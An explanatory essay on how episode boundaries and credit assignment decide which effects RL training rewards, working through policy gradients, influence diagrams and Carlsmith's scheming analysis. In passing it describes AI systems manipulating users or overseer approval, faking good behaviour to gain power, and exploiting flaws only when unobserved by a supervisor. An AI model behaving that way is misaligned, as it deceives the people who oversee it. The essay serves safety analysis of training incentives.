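# Episode Boundaries and Credit Assignment: How to Work Out What a Training Run Can Reward

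## What it means for training to reward an effect

A training procedure runs a machine-learning system, such as a chatbot or a game-playing program, scores what it did, and adjusts its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. No score covers everything the behaviour led to. For example, a chatbot's reply may please a reader and also bring them back the next day, but be scored only on whether it pleased them. Credit assignment is the part of training that determines how much of a score goes to each action or internal computation. An episode is the stretch of behaviour whose rewards the procedure adds up to score the actions in it. Together, credit assignment and episode boundaries largely determine which effects a training run can reward.

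A developer who does not want a chatbot to make its users dependent on it needs to know whether the training run rewards dependence. To find out, the developer needs the details of how scores change the model, which a plain description of the run ("we reward helpful replies") leaves out.

### The parts of a training run

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write a reply, the model draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training chatbots. For example, if someone asks a chatbot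 how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt and it writes a reply of 120 tokens, the probability of that reply is the product of 120 token probabilities.

A loss is a number that measures how badly the model did. When a model learns by imitating existing text, the loss at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If a person has written a model answer to the wine question and its next word is "salt", a model that gave "salt" a probability of 0.25 incurs a loss of 1.39, and one that gave it 0.5 incurs 0.69. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight slightly the other way:

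new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The resulting change to the weights is the update.

Imitation needs a text to imitate. In reinforcement learning the model acts for itself and receives a reward, a number for how good the result was, and the update makes well-rewarded actions more probable. Say a scorer reads the wine reply and gives it 0.8 out of 1. (When the training uses human feedback, the scorer is usually a second model that has learned to predict which replies people prefer.) The return is the sum of the rewards that count towards an action's score. Where rewards arrive over many steps, designers often shrink the later ones with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

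return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return. The wine reply has a single reward, so its return is 0.8. In the standard chatbot setup that Lambert describes, one prompt and one reply make up an episode, the reward covers the whole reply, and γ is usually 1, which means no discounting.

Whether 0.8 is good depends on what the chatbot normally gets. The advantage measures an outcome against a baseline: if replies to this question average 0.5, the advantage is +0.3. The simplest reinforcement-learning methods for language models, known as policy gradients, then make this update:

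change in weights = learning rate × advantage × gradient of the reply's log-probability

An advantage of +0.3 pushes up the probability of all 120 tokens in the reply. If the reply had scored 0.3, the advantage would have been −0.2, and the same formula would have pushed their probability down.

The last term to define is the stop-gradient, which leaves a quantity's value unchanged but makes the gradient calculation treat it as a constant. It is used when a quantity in the loss depends on the weights but the designer wants the update to treat it as fixed. Suppose the developer wants a running forecast, after each token of the wine reply, of the score still to come. This is a value estimate, a learned prediction of future reward. Training moves each forecast towards a target, which is any reward just received plus the next forecast. The same weights produce both forecasts, so without a stop-gradient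 on the target, an ordinary gradient step could also close the gap by moving the target towards the current forecast.

*Higher-order derivatives*, a tutorial for the numerical-computing library JAX, gives an example with three weights. The earlier forecast is −0.1, the reward is 1 and the next forecast is 0.1, so the target is 1.1, which is 1.2 above the earlier forecast. With a stop-gradient on the target, the three weights change by 1.2, 2.4 and −1.2, before the learning rate is applied. Without it, they change by −1.2, 1.2 and −1.2. The first weight moves in the opposite direction because the second calculation includes the target's dependence on the weights, which exists in both cases but which the stop-gradient leaves out.

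So a model can influence a quantity without that influence affecting the update. However, a quantity can carry credit even if the calculation holds it constant. For example, the policy-gradient formula treats the score of 0.8 as a constant and computes no gradient through the scorer. The score still carries credit because it helps set the advantage, which multiplies the whole update.

### When a computation profits from its effects

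Training can reward a computation inside a model for an effect if producing the effect changes the update in that computation's favour. An effect is credited if it changes the update to the computation that caused it, whether or not the change favours that computation. It is uncredited if no update to that computation depends on the effect.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems aim at, gives the example of a circuit that makes a system more likely to grab trash when trash is in view. If grabbing trash in that situation brings high reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits that led to the action, including this one, which then has more influence over the system's behaviour.

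In the wine reply, suppose one computation in the chatbot adds a compliment on the user's taste in shirts, which raises the score from 0.8 to 0.9. The advantage rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so the update reinforces that computation more strongly. Suppose another computation ends the reply with a teaser ("ask me tomorrow about the one stain nobody can shift"), and the user returns the next day for a conversation that scores highly. If that score is used only in the update to the next day's reply, it doesn't reinforce the teaser. If the teaser also lowers the first day's score by 0.05, the update works against it.

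An action's scored window is the set of later outcomes whose loss or reward is used in the update to that action. Here, the window for today's reply contains only today's score. Training like this, which gives an action no credit for effects beyond a short window, is called myopic.

The same weights write both replies, so the model collects more reward overall when the teaser brings the user back. But tomorrow's high score strengthens whatever computations produced tomorrow's reply, including those that had no part in bringing the user back. It strengthens the computation behind the teaser only to the extent that this computation also helps produce tomorrow's reply. Training therefore rewards an effect only if credit reaches the computation that caused it, even if the model collects more reward overall.

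### Present, hidden, revealed, pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides four terms for describing this gap between what would raise performance and what a learner can learn to do. The paper studies systems that change the distribution of their own future inputs. For instance, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better, or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. The table lists the four terms alongside the example of a chatbot that could similarly raise its average score by driving away people with hard questions, who give it lower scores.

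| Term | Meaning | In the chatbot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The behaviour would raise performance. | Replies that put off people with hard questions would raise next month's average score. |
| Hidden | The incentive is present, but the learner would not learn the behaviour at above-chance rates, even with unlimited capacity and training. | Each update uses only the score of the reply it adjusts, so putting people off earns a reply nothing. |
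| Revealed | The learner would learn the behaviour at above-chance rates, given enough capacity and training. | The developer now runs twenty copies, each with its own users, and every month replaces the worst with duplicates of the best. |
| Pursued | The learner actually does it. | The surviving copies do put people off. |

The developer changed neither the scorer nor the reward between the second row and the third. Krueger and colleagues conclude more generally that a performance metric specifies only the ends, while the choice of learning algorithm helps specify the means. Their experiments support this on a small scale, since adding this kind of selection on top of ordinary training revealed hidden incentives. Someone who reviews only the reward function can therefore miss the change that matters.

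Hiding an incentive is common and often deliberate. Any predictive model would do better on its final test by fitting the test answers, and developers hide that incentive by keeping the test data away from the learner. But hiding an incentive gives weaker protection than a ban, since the behaviour can still occur by accident. It is also hard to confirm from the outside that an incentive was hidden, because a learner that behaves well in one run may have failed to pursue a revealed incentive for lack of capacity or data, because other incentives dominated, or by chance.

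### Two meanings of "episode"

Textbooks usually define an episode informally. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes tasks where interaction "breaks naturally into episodes", such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. It is much less clear where the natural break comes for a chatbot that talks to the same person every day.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, distinguishes two senses of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit of time, such as a game of chess or one interaction with a user, that designers have chosen to call an episode and that ends with a reward. The incentivized episode is the span, counted from a given action, over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences. A model could ignore consequences after that span, and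 no training update would push it to consider them.

His example shows how the length of a training run limits the incentivized episode. If a run starts on 1 January 2023 and finishes on 1 July, no update can depend on anything that happens more than six months after an action, because the updates have ended by then. The run therefore cannot punish a model for indifference to anything later than that, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long. For an action in early June, the limit is about a month. If the procedure rewards only gold coins collected within ten minutes, the limit is ten minutes, however long the run lasts.

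Carlsmith means a causal dependence, in which the model acts, the action leads to some number of coins, and an update then reflects that number. He sets aside the case of a supervisor who predicts the coins and rewards the action before any appear. For example, a company might reward a model today for decisions that look likely to raise profits in ten years. Those profits fall outside the window, but the run still rewards decisions that look good for long-term profit. If the supervisor is capable enough, the highest-scoring policy may be one that actually aims at profits a decade away.

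The intuitive episode can differ from the period over which training rewards effects. Designers tend to choose a unit based on where they give the reward, where the environment resets, or where one unit has no obvious way to affect the next, and in those cases the intuitive episode is often a fair guide. But the label affects the update only where the code acts on it, for instance by cutting off a sum of rewards. A designer can therefore call too short or too long a stretch an episode. For example, they might call a whole conversation one episode when the update to each reply uses only that reply's score.

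Carlsmith illustrates the problem with an agent that makes one choice a day, where the designers call each day an episode. The agent can take 1 unit of reward for itself (defect) or give 10 units to the next day's agent (cooperate). If yesterday's agent cooperated, today's agent gets 10 for cooperating or 11 for defecting. If yesterday's agent defected, today's agent gets 0 or 1. Defecting yields 1 more either way, so an update that compares today's actions by today's reward favours defection, even though steady cooperation would yield far more reward over the run. In that case, the incentivized episode is one day long, which matches the designers' label.

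He does not treat this as settled for every algorithm. If the baseline averages over good and bad days, any choice made on a good day looks better than expected, and he leaves open whether that could reinforce the policies that lead to good days, at least early on. As long as today's choice is statistically independent of yesterday's, a good day raises the reward for both options equally, and defection keeps its lead of 1. Once the choices are correlated, cooperation occurs more often on good days and the argument no longer holds. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, settled into cooperation in some of Krueger and colleagues' runs, although they had set it to ignore all future reward.

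Recent writing on AI motives mostly uses "episode" in the incentivized sense. For example, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* describes on-episode reward as "reward that reinforces their current action in RL". The concept has critics, including a reader of Carlsmith's post who thinks it is confused, but it is far more useful for analyzing a training run than the designer's label.

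The effects that training rewards can differ from the goals the model learns. A model rewarded only for coins collected within ten minutes could still come to pursue coins over all time. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

### A procedure

Carlsmith's own advice is to look closely at the details of the training process and then to experiment. Spelled out, that becomes five steps.

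1. Write down the update: the formula that changes the weights, with every quantity in it that the model's behaviour can influence. For the wine reply these are the score and, if it comes from the chatbot's other replies, the baseline.
2. Draw the scored window. Pick one action, mark the later outcomes whose loss or reward enters the update to that action, and note where a stop-gradient cuts a path.
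3. Look for other routes by which an effect outside the window could still pay. Selection among copies is one, and correlation between one episode and the next is another.
4. Test the result in a setting simple enough that a learner would be sure to pursue the incentive if the training revealed it.
5. Decide where credit should stop, and change the update if it stops somewhere else. The developer of the wine chatbot might be content for a reply to earn nothing from the user's return the next day. The developer of a tutoring program, whose lessons ought to pay off a week later, probably would not.

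## Reading the credited effects off the update rule

The wine reply needed only one advantage and one log-probability, because a single reply made up the whole episode. When an episode contains several actions, such as the moves in a game or the replies in a conversation, the policy-gradient update adds up one term per action:

change in weights = learning rate × Σₜ mₜ · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ means "the gradient of". The multiplier mₜ is a number such as the return or the advantage.

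To find out which effects a run credits, a reader of the training code needs to check which actions get a term in the update, which rewards go into each term's multiplier, and which quantities the gradient calculation treats as constants.

### Where the formula comes from

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the formula in five steps. The aim is to raise the average return over all the trajectories that could occur, where a trajectory is the full record of one episode. Its probability is a product of factors that belong to the world (p) and factors that belong to the model (π):

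P(trajectory) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · …

The factor p(s₀) is the chance of starting in situation s₀, and p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) is the chance that action a₀ leads from there to s₁. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting and transition probabilities contribute zero gradient to this sum because the derivation assumes that the model's weights don't affect them. That leaves the gradients of the model's log-probabilities, each multiplied by the return.

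Training can still credit an action for its effects on the environment. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the environment strongly affects which trajectories the agent samples, even though its gradient never appears in the update rule. Suppose a chatbot's first reply calms an angry customer, and the second reply scores well as a result. No gradient passes through the customer, but if the episode covers both replies, the higher score goes into the first reply's multiplier.

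The last step removes the rewards that came before each action from that action's multiplier. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains why. A model can raise the probability of one option only by lowering others, so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own choices. Multiplying that gradient by a reward settled before the choice still gives an average of zero, so the reward adds only noise. Dropping these rewards removes almost half the terms and leaves the average update unchanged. Dropping a reward that comes after the action can change the average update, because the action may have caused that reward.

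### Actions, rewards and constants

An action with no term in the update rule gets no update of its own. If a developer trains only on the last reply of each conversation, the update affects earlier replies only through shared weights, even though those replies may have decided how the conversation went. The developer also chooses what counts as one action. As Lambert notes, many implementations treat a chatbot's whole reply as a single action, so every token in it gets the same multiplier.

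The rewards in the multiplier determine the scored window. Say a user asks a vague question, and the chatbot can either guess what they mean or ask. Guessing scores 0.6, and the next reply averages 0.5. Asking scores 0.4, and the next reply averages 0.9. If the multiplier contains only the reply's own score, training favours guessing. If it also contains the next reply's score, training favours asking, because asking totals 1.3 on average and guessing totals 1.1.

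A longer window also includes rewards that the action did not affect. Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) compares this to paying a chief executive a fraction of the quarter's earnings without knowing whether they deserve it. Some payments reward bad decisions, but the errors should cancel over many quarters. A longer window therefore makes the update noisier, so training needs more data.

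The choice of constants is the easiest to overlook, because two versions of the code can contain the same quantity and credit it differently. A good example is the penalty that developers use to stop a chatbot drifting too far from the model it started as. The penalty estimates the KL divergence, which is the average, over replies that the current model writes, of this log-ratio:

log (reply's probability under the current model ÷ its probability under the starting model)

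The weights affect this average by changing the log-ratio of any given reply and by changing which replies the model writes. If the developer subtracts the penalty from the reward, the code treats the log-ratio as a constant, so the update covers only the change in which replies the model writes. If the developer adds the penalty to the loss instead, the code differentiates the log-ratios of replies already written, and the update misses the change in which replies the model writes.

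Putting the plain log-ratio penalty in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Tang and Munos show that putting it in the loss gives an average gradient of zero, for the same reason that earlier rewards drop out. A penalty in the loss therefore doesn't, on average, pull the model towards the starting model.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the difference by training two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on maths problems. Training was stable with the log-ratio in the reward, but with it in the loss, training became unstable at two of the four penalty strengths for Qwen and three of four for Llama. A second popular estimate of the same divergence has a biased gradient in both places, yet training collapsed with it in the reward and was stable with it in the loss. Stable training is therefore weak evidence that credit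 goes where the designer intended.

Code that computes the penalty one token at a time can also leave an effect uncredited within a single reply. An early token may steer the reply towards words that the starting model gives low probability. As Tang and Munos explain, a token-by-token loss penalizes each token for its own divergence but ignores its effect on the divergence of later tokens.

### The term that training leaves out

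The derivation assumed that the weights don't affect where an episode starts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the matching assumption about the world's transitions during an episode. Their gradients never appear "because P is independent of θ", where P is the transitions and θ is the weights.

The assumption about starts can fail in a live product. Cursor, a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, who work on Tab, report that the company releases new versions throughout the day and trains on the resulting data. When a programmer accepts a suggestion, it becomes part of the file from which the next request starts. If each request counts as an episode, the weights help determine how later episodes start.

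Write ρ(s) for the probability that an episode starts in situation s, and V(s) for the average return from there. The expected reward is then the sum of ρ(s)V(s) over all possible starts. If the weights affect both factors, the product rule gives two sums:

∇ Σ ρ(s)V(s) = Σ ρ(s)∇V(s) + Σ V(s)∇ρ(s)

The sum with ∇V measures how a change in the weights alters the results from each start while the mix of starts stays fixed, and the sum with ∇ρ measures how it alters the mix while those results stay fixed. Ordinary training computes only the sum with ∇V. *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (2020) sets out the standard proof, which moves the gradient inside the average over starts so that it acts on V alone. This is correct as long as the weights don't affect the mix of starts. If they do, the same code still runs without any warning.

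More data doesn't recover the missing sum. As with the teaser in the wine reply, the update credits the reward from a good start to the actions in the new episode, not to the earlier action that led to it. One remedy is to estimate the extra sum separately. *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a formula of this kind for parameters that shape the environment. A simpler remedy is to lengthen the episode until it contains both the action and the later situation, so that the later situation is no longer a start.

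A similar gap can occur within an episode. The exact gradient of the discounted return from the start of the episode also multiplies the term for step t by γᵗ. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) shows that an update without this factor captures how the weights change the value of each situation, but does not properly account for how they change which situations come up.

### The cooperation game in numbers

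The game from *Scheming AIs*, in which an agent either takes 1 today or gives 10 to tomorrow's agent, is small enough to work out both sums. Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates, and suppose it makes each day's choice independently. It gets 10 on any day that follows a cooperation and 1 on any day it defects, so its average daily reward is

10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p

Always defecting earns 1 a day and always cooperating earns 10. The full slope is +9, which favours cooperation.

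If each day is an episode and yesterday's agent cooperated with probability q, today's average reward is 10q + 1 − p. With q fixed, the slope in p is −1, so training favours defection. The missing +10 is in the sum with ∇ρ, because a higher p makes good starts more common and a good start is worth 10 more than a bad one.

This can be seen in the individual updates for an agent with a single weight θ that cooperates with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient of the log-probability of today's choice is 1 − p if the agent cooperates and −p if it defects. At p = 0.5 these are +0.5 and −0.5, and the four cases in the table are equally common. A positive update to θ makes cooperation more likely.

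| Yesterday | Today | Reward | Push (reward × gradient) | Push with a baseline of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | 10 | +5.00 | +2.25 |
| Cooperated | Defects | 11 | −5.50 | −2.75 |
| Defected | Cooperates | 0 | 0.00 | −2.75 |
| Defected | Defects | 1 | −0.50 | +2.25 |
| **Average** | | **5.5** | **−0.25** | **−0.25** |

Cooperating on a good day gets a push of +5, but defecting on a good day is just as common and gets a slightly larger push the other way, so the two together give no credit for the cooperation that made the day good. The last column bears on Carlsmith's doubt about baselines. If the choices are independent, subtracting the average reward changes every push but leaves their average at −0.25, whereas the full gradient would be +2.25.

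If training follows these updates, p falls towards zero and the average reward falls from 5.5 to 1, even though every average update improves the day's reward given what happened the day before. Krueger and colleagues' simple policy-gradient agents did learn to defect, though some other algorithms can still learn to cooperate.

When the multiplier stops at the end of the day, the update does not credit today's action with tomorrow's 10. Carlsmith describes a tempting argument for the opposite conclusion, that training must implicitly maximize reward over the whole run because the agent's choices affect how much reward it gets later. That would follow if today's multiplier included tomorrow's reward. The slope would then be −1 + 10 = +9, or −1 + 10γ with discounting, which favours cooperation for any γ above 0.1. Carlsmith compares training with the end-of-day cutoff to causal decision theory,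 which judges an action by what it causes and gives it no credit for being the kind of choice that would have put the agent in a better position to begin with.

### Partial agency

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) argues that omissions of this kind are a single phenomenon, which Demski and his colleagues had been describing under three names.

One name is "stop-gradients", which he illustrates with game theory. A player's strategy affects the payoff through the moves it produces and through how opponents react to knowing it. A Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, assumes each player optimizes the moves and treats the opponents' reaction as fixed. In the game of chicken, a driver could win by going straight more often than in the equilibrium, because an opponent who knows the driver's strategy will swerve.

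Another term is "myopia", which fits training that repeats the game many times but scores each round separately. Demski's own term is "directionality", meaning that an optimizer changes one thing to fit another and never the reverse. For example, when beliefs and the world disagree, a good predictor changes its beliefs rather than the world.

He brings the three together by writing the loss as a function in which the weights appear twice, once through the quality of the current answer and once through the influence of earlier answers on the current question. Training differentiates through the answer and ignores the influence. The cooperation game has the same structure, with p in place of the answer and q in place of the influence.

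Demski also explains why a habit of manipulation would tend to die out. Suppose some part of a network does slightly worse on one question in order to make a later question easy. Every part that can answer the easy question shares the credit, including "parasites" that did nothing to make it easy, but only the manipulating part is penalized for the worse answer. It can survive if it also happens to be the part that exploits the easy question, but he considers that situation fragile. The argument applies only if the questions are separate training instances. It would not apply to successive tokens in a text, for instance, because a language model's computations at one token can receive credit for its predictions at later ones.

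An agent that used every channel of influence would score higher overall, so partial agency needs explaining. Demski tentatively answers that selection processes produce it by default because "learning is basically episodic", meaning that a learner has to do roughly the same thing many times and get feedback each time. Even without a hard reset, an environment that keeps returning to the same states creates a soft boundary between attempts. Discounting also creates one, by making the distant future count for so little that it is effectively another episode. He does not claim that every learning algorithm works this way.

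*The Credit Assignment Problem* says that dividing experience into episodes makes a strong assumption, that each episode's rewards depend only on what happened in that episode. An animal can't divide its life that way. The paper leaves open whether policy gradients strictly need episodes, but suggests that without episodes they probably depend on the learner getting into the same situation repeatedly, so that the noise can cancel out.

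A reader's reply to *Partial Agency* offers a more specific explanation. An algorithm outside the universe could simulate all of history, score it at the end, improve the agent and run everything again, and it would miss none of the agent's effects. A real algorithm has to cut history into data points, and it usually treats them as independent draws from a fixed distribution. This assumption rules out any influence of one data point on the next, so the gradients can't reward that influence. For policy gradients, this explains exactly why ∇ρ is missing, since a fixed distribution of starts has zero gradient.

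Demski first accepted this explanation and later called it a red herring. His counterexample is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs all computable hypotheses and does not assume independent data. A hypothesis that manipulates the data loses some accuracy by doing so, while a rival can predict the manipulated data equally well without that loss. The rival gains weight until the manipulator has too little influence to continue. The reader replied that independence was meant to explain many of the cases, not all of them. The counterexample does show that removing the independence assumption is not enough to make training reward manipulation. The update must also credit whatever did the manipulating.

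Another reader objected that a model can be myopic without being directional. A model trained on one question at a time has no incentive to influence the next question, but it could still lower its loss on the current one by tampering with the stored answer. Demski agreed that the notions aren't equivalent. Changing the stored answer alters the loss that the update uses, so the tampering falls inside the scored window, and a short window doesn't protect against it.

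### Stable and optimal

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction for predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that forecasts a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data it brings about, holding those data fixed. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss when the data change with the model. Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining on fresh data converges to a stable model.

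A version of their coin example shows the difference. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.7, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The stable forecast is 0.75, which makes the coin land heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 0.83, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. It is further from the coin's actual chance of heads, but its average squared error is lower because it makes the coin more predictable.

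Stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable models can be far from optimal. Which is better depends on the task. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that forecasters who maximize their full expected score, including their influence on the outcome, generally don't report what they believe. The designer of a forecasting system therefore has a reason to leave that influence out of the update, whereas an agent in the cooperation game loses nine-tenths of the reward it could have had if its influence is left out.

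## Drawing the scored window as a causal influence diagram

Reading the update rule term by term works well for one or two actions, but a drawing is easier to check when a run has many actions, scores and side effects. The usual drawing is a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and whose marked nodes show an agent's decisions and the numbers it tries to raise. A designer can follow the arrows to find which parts of the world the agent could influence to raise those numbers.

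### Nodes, arrows and the path test

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set out the version that most later work builds on. It has three kinds of node:

- A decision node is a choice that the agent makes.
- A utility node is a number that the agent tries to make large. If there are several, the agent maximizes the expected value of their sum.
- A chance node is anything else that matters, such as a user's mood.

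An arrow from X into a chance or utility node means that X affects that node. An arrow from X into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the value of X before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

In one example, a recommender picks posts for a user. The posts affect the user's clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. The designers want clicks, but they don't want the system to get them by shifting the user's opinions. They therefore need to know whether the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions, meaning that it can gain utility by influencing them.

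To define this for any variable X, let X_d be the value X would take if the agent chose d. Let U(X_d) be the total utility if X took that value while the agent's actual choice determined everything else. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative choice d gives

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where both averages take into account what the agent knows when it chooses. Suppose political posts are the recommender's best choice and users click on half of them. If users with the opinions that apolitical posts would have given them would click on only 40% of the same posts, the two sides are 0.4 and 0.5, and the recommender has an incentive to control opinions.

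Checking this definition requires numbers, but a simpler test needs only the arrows. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node:

D → … → X → … → U

If no path leads from D to X, changing the decision wouldn't change X, and if no path leads from X to U, changing X wouldn't change the utility. In either case the two averages are equal. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why the path has to start at the decision. An earlier definition counted any variable the agent would benefit from controlling, so under it a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if no move could bring that about.

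### Three replies, drawn three times

Suppose a customer-service chatbot writes three replies, D1 to D3. S1 to S3 are the states of the conversation after each reply, including the customer's mood, and U1 to U3 are the scores a scorer gives those states. Each state depends on the latest reply and the previous state. The chatbot reads S1 before it writes D2, and S2 before it writes D3.

The arrows are the same in all three drawings below. A star marks each score that enters the update to D1, and the other scores are chance nodes relative to D1.

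```
Own score          All later scores   Final score only

D1    D2    D3     D1    D2    D3     D1    D2    D3
↓  ↗  ↓  ↗  ↓      ↓  ↗  ↓  ↗  ↓      ↓  ↗  ↓  ↗  ↓
S1 →  S2 →  S3     S1 →  S2 →  S3     S1 →  S2 →  S3
↓     ↓     ↓      ↓     ↓     ↓      ↓     ↓     ↓
U1*   U2    U3     U1*   U2*   U3*    U1    U2    U3*
```

The path test gives these control incentives on states:

| Scores in each update | D1 | D2 | D3 |
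|---|---|---|---|
| The reply's own score | S1 | S2 | S3 |
| The reply's own score and all later ones | S1, S2, S3 | S2, S3 | S3 |
| The final score only | S1, S2, S3 | S2, S3 | S3 |

When each reply earns only its own score, D1 still affects S2 and S3, because a rude first reply can spoil the rest of the conversation. But no path leads from S2 or S3 to U1, so influencing them can't raise the first reply's score.

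The other two schemes give the same lists of states, but they can reward different behaviour. Suppose the chatbot could open with tedious questions that lower U1 by 0.3, leave U2 unchanged and raise U3 by 0.2. Training on all later scores would discourage the questions because the total falls by 0.1, while training on the final score would encourage them because U3 rises.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for any number of steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action has a control incentive on every state and reward from the current step to the end of the episode. MONA instead scores each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the action will be later. The action then has control incentives only on the current step's state, reward and approval. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate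 the approval, for example by making a poor plan look promising.

### One diagram per decision

An influence diagram assumes that the agent maximizes the sum of its utility nodes, so a single diagram with all three decisions, and all three scores as utility nodes, describes the run that uses all later scores. If the code scores each reply only on its own, the path D1 → S1 → S2 → U2 in that diagram would suggest an incentive that training never gives D1. Deleting arrows to break every such path would remove the false incentive, but it would also hide real effects of the first reply.

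The remedy is to draw a separate diagram for each decision. Each diagram's utility nodes are the scores in that decision's multiplier, and all other decisions become chance nodes that keep their arrows. The arrows are needed because a decision can have effects through a later reply. For example, the first reply might make a suggestion that the second reply picks up, along the path D1 → S1 → D2 → S2.

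Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), gives this method a formal basis. When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one can depend on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a lock with two dials that opens only when both are set to 9. If the agent sets the first dial to 9, it has an incentive to control the second dial's position. If it sets the first dial to 8, the second dial's position makes no difference.

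A chance node can stand for any rule the other decisions might follow. Carey therefore proves that if the path test finds no incentive after this replacement, there is none whatever rules those decisions follow. If the test finds a path, there may still be no incentive, as with the second dial when the first is at 8.

### Shared weights, cut arrows and outside effects

A node θ with arrows to D1, D2 and D3 shows that the same weights write all three replies. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proves that in the update for a graph like this, each action's multiplier is the sum of all the scores downstream of it. In the chatbot's graph, D1's multiplier is U1 + U2 + U3, D2's is U2 + U3 and D3's is U3. A run that scores each reply on its own keeps only the first term of each sum.

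The updates to all three replies change θ, but sharing weights doesn't give the first reply credit for its effect on the second, as with the teaser in the wine reply. The decision node should therefore not be θ. If it were, every score would be downstream of the decision, and the path test would give the same incentives for any window. Using θ as the decision node suits a method that compares whole policies by their total reward.

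A stop-gradient appears as a crossed-out arrow. In the earlier example of a running forecast, the crossed-out arrow runs from the weights to the target. A crossed-out arrow can also mark the influence of the weights on how episodes start, which ordinary training omits. A designer can also cut a path on purpose, which is called using a path-specific objective.

Before crossing out an arrow, the designer should check whether the quantity also enters the multiplier. Schulman and colleagues' formula has one part for scores that multiply a log-probability gradient and another for scores that the calculation differentiates directly. A chatbot's score usually belongs to the first part, so the path from D1 to U1 stays.

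Baselines need the same check. Schulman and colleagues show that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged if the baseline uses only nodes that the action doesn't influence. Suppose the code scores each reply on its own but subtracts the average score of the conversation. D1's multiplier becomes

U1 − (U1 + U2 + U3)/3 = ⅔U1 − ⅓U2 − ⅓U3

The first reply's reward now rises if later replies score badly. The designer meant to leave U2 and U3 outside the window, but the baseline included them with a negative sign.

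An effect outside the window appears as a node with no path to a utility node. For the chatbot, this node could represent whether the customer comes back next month, with an incoming arrow from S3 and no outgoing arrows. The node is worth drawing because, if the company later starts to reward return visits, adding one arrow from it to a utility node will show that the chatbot has an incentive to encourage them in all three replies.

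Training can affect an outcome even when there is no control incentive on it. Everitt and colleagues' definition of a control incentive excludes side effects, even those that every optimal policy produces. Carey defines an impact incentive to cover these side effects. It exists if every optimal policy changes a variable relative to some baseline policy. A diagram allows an impact incentive whenever the variable and a utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if no path runs from one to the other. For example, a recommender may show persuasive videos because users already like to click on them, and change those users' preferences as a by-product.

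### Four algorithms in the same world

The arrows also have to match the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen action is not always the one that takes place, for instance because a supervisor overrides it. They compared four algorithms:

- Q-learning keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation. It moves the estimate for the executed action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.
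- Virtual Sarsa does the same, but uses the next action that the agent's policy would pick.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that really takes place, after any override.
- Evolution strategies try variations of the whole policy and favour those with more total reward.

In one test, the agent first chooses to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. Completing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw earns 1 more in either place. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which earns −3.

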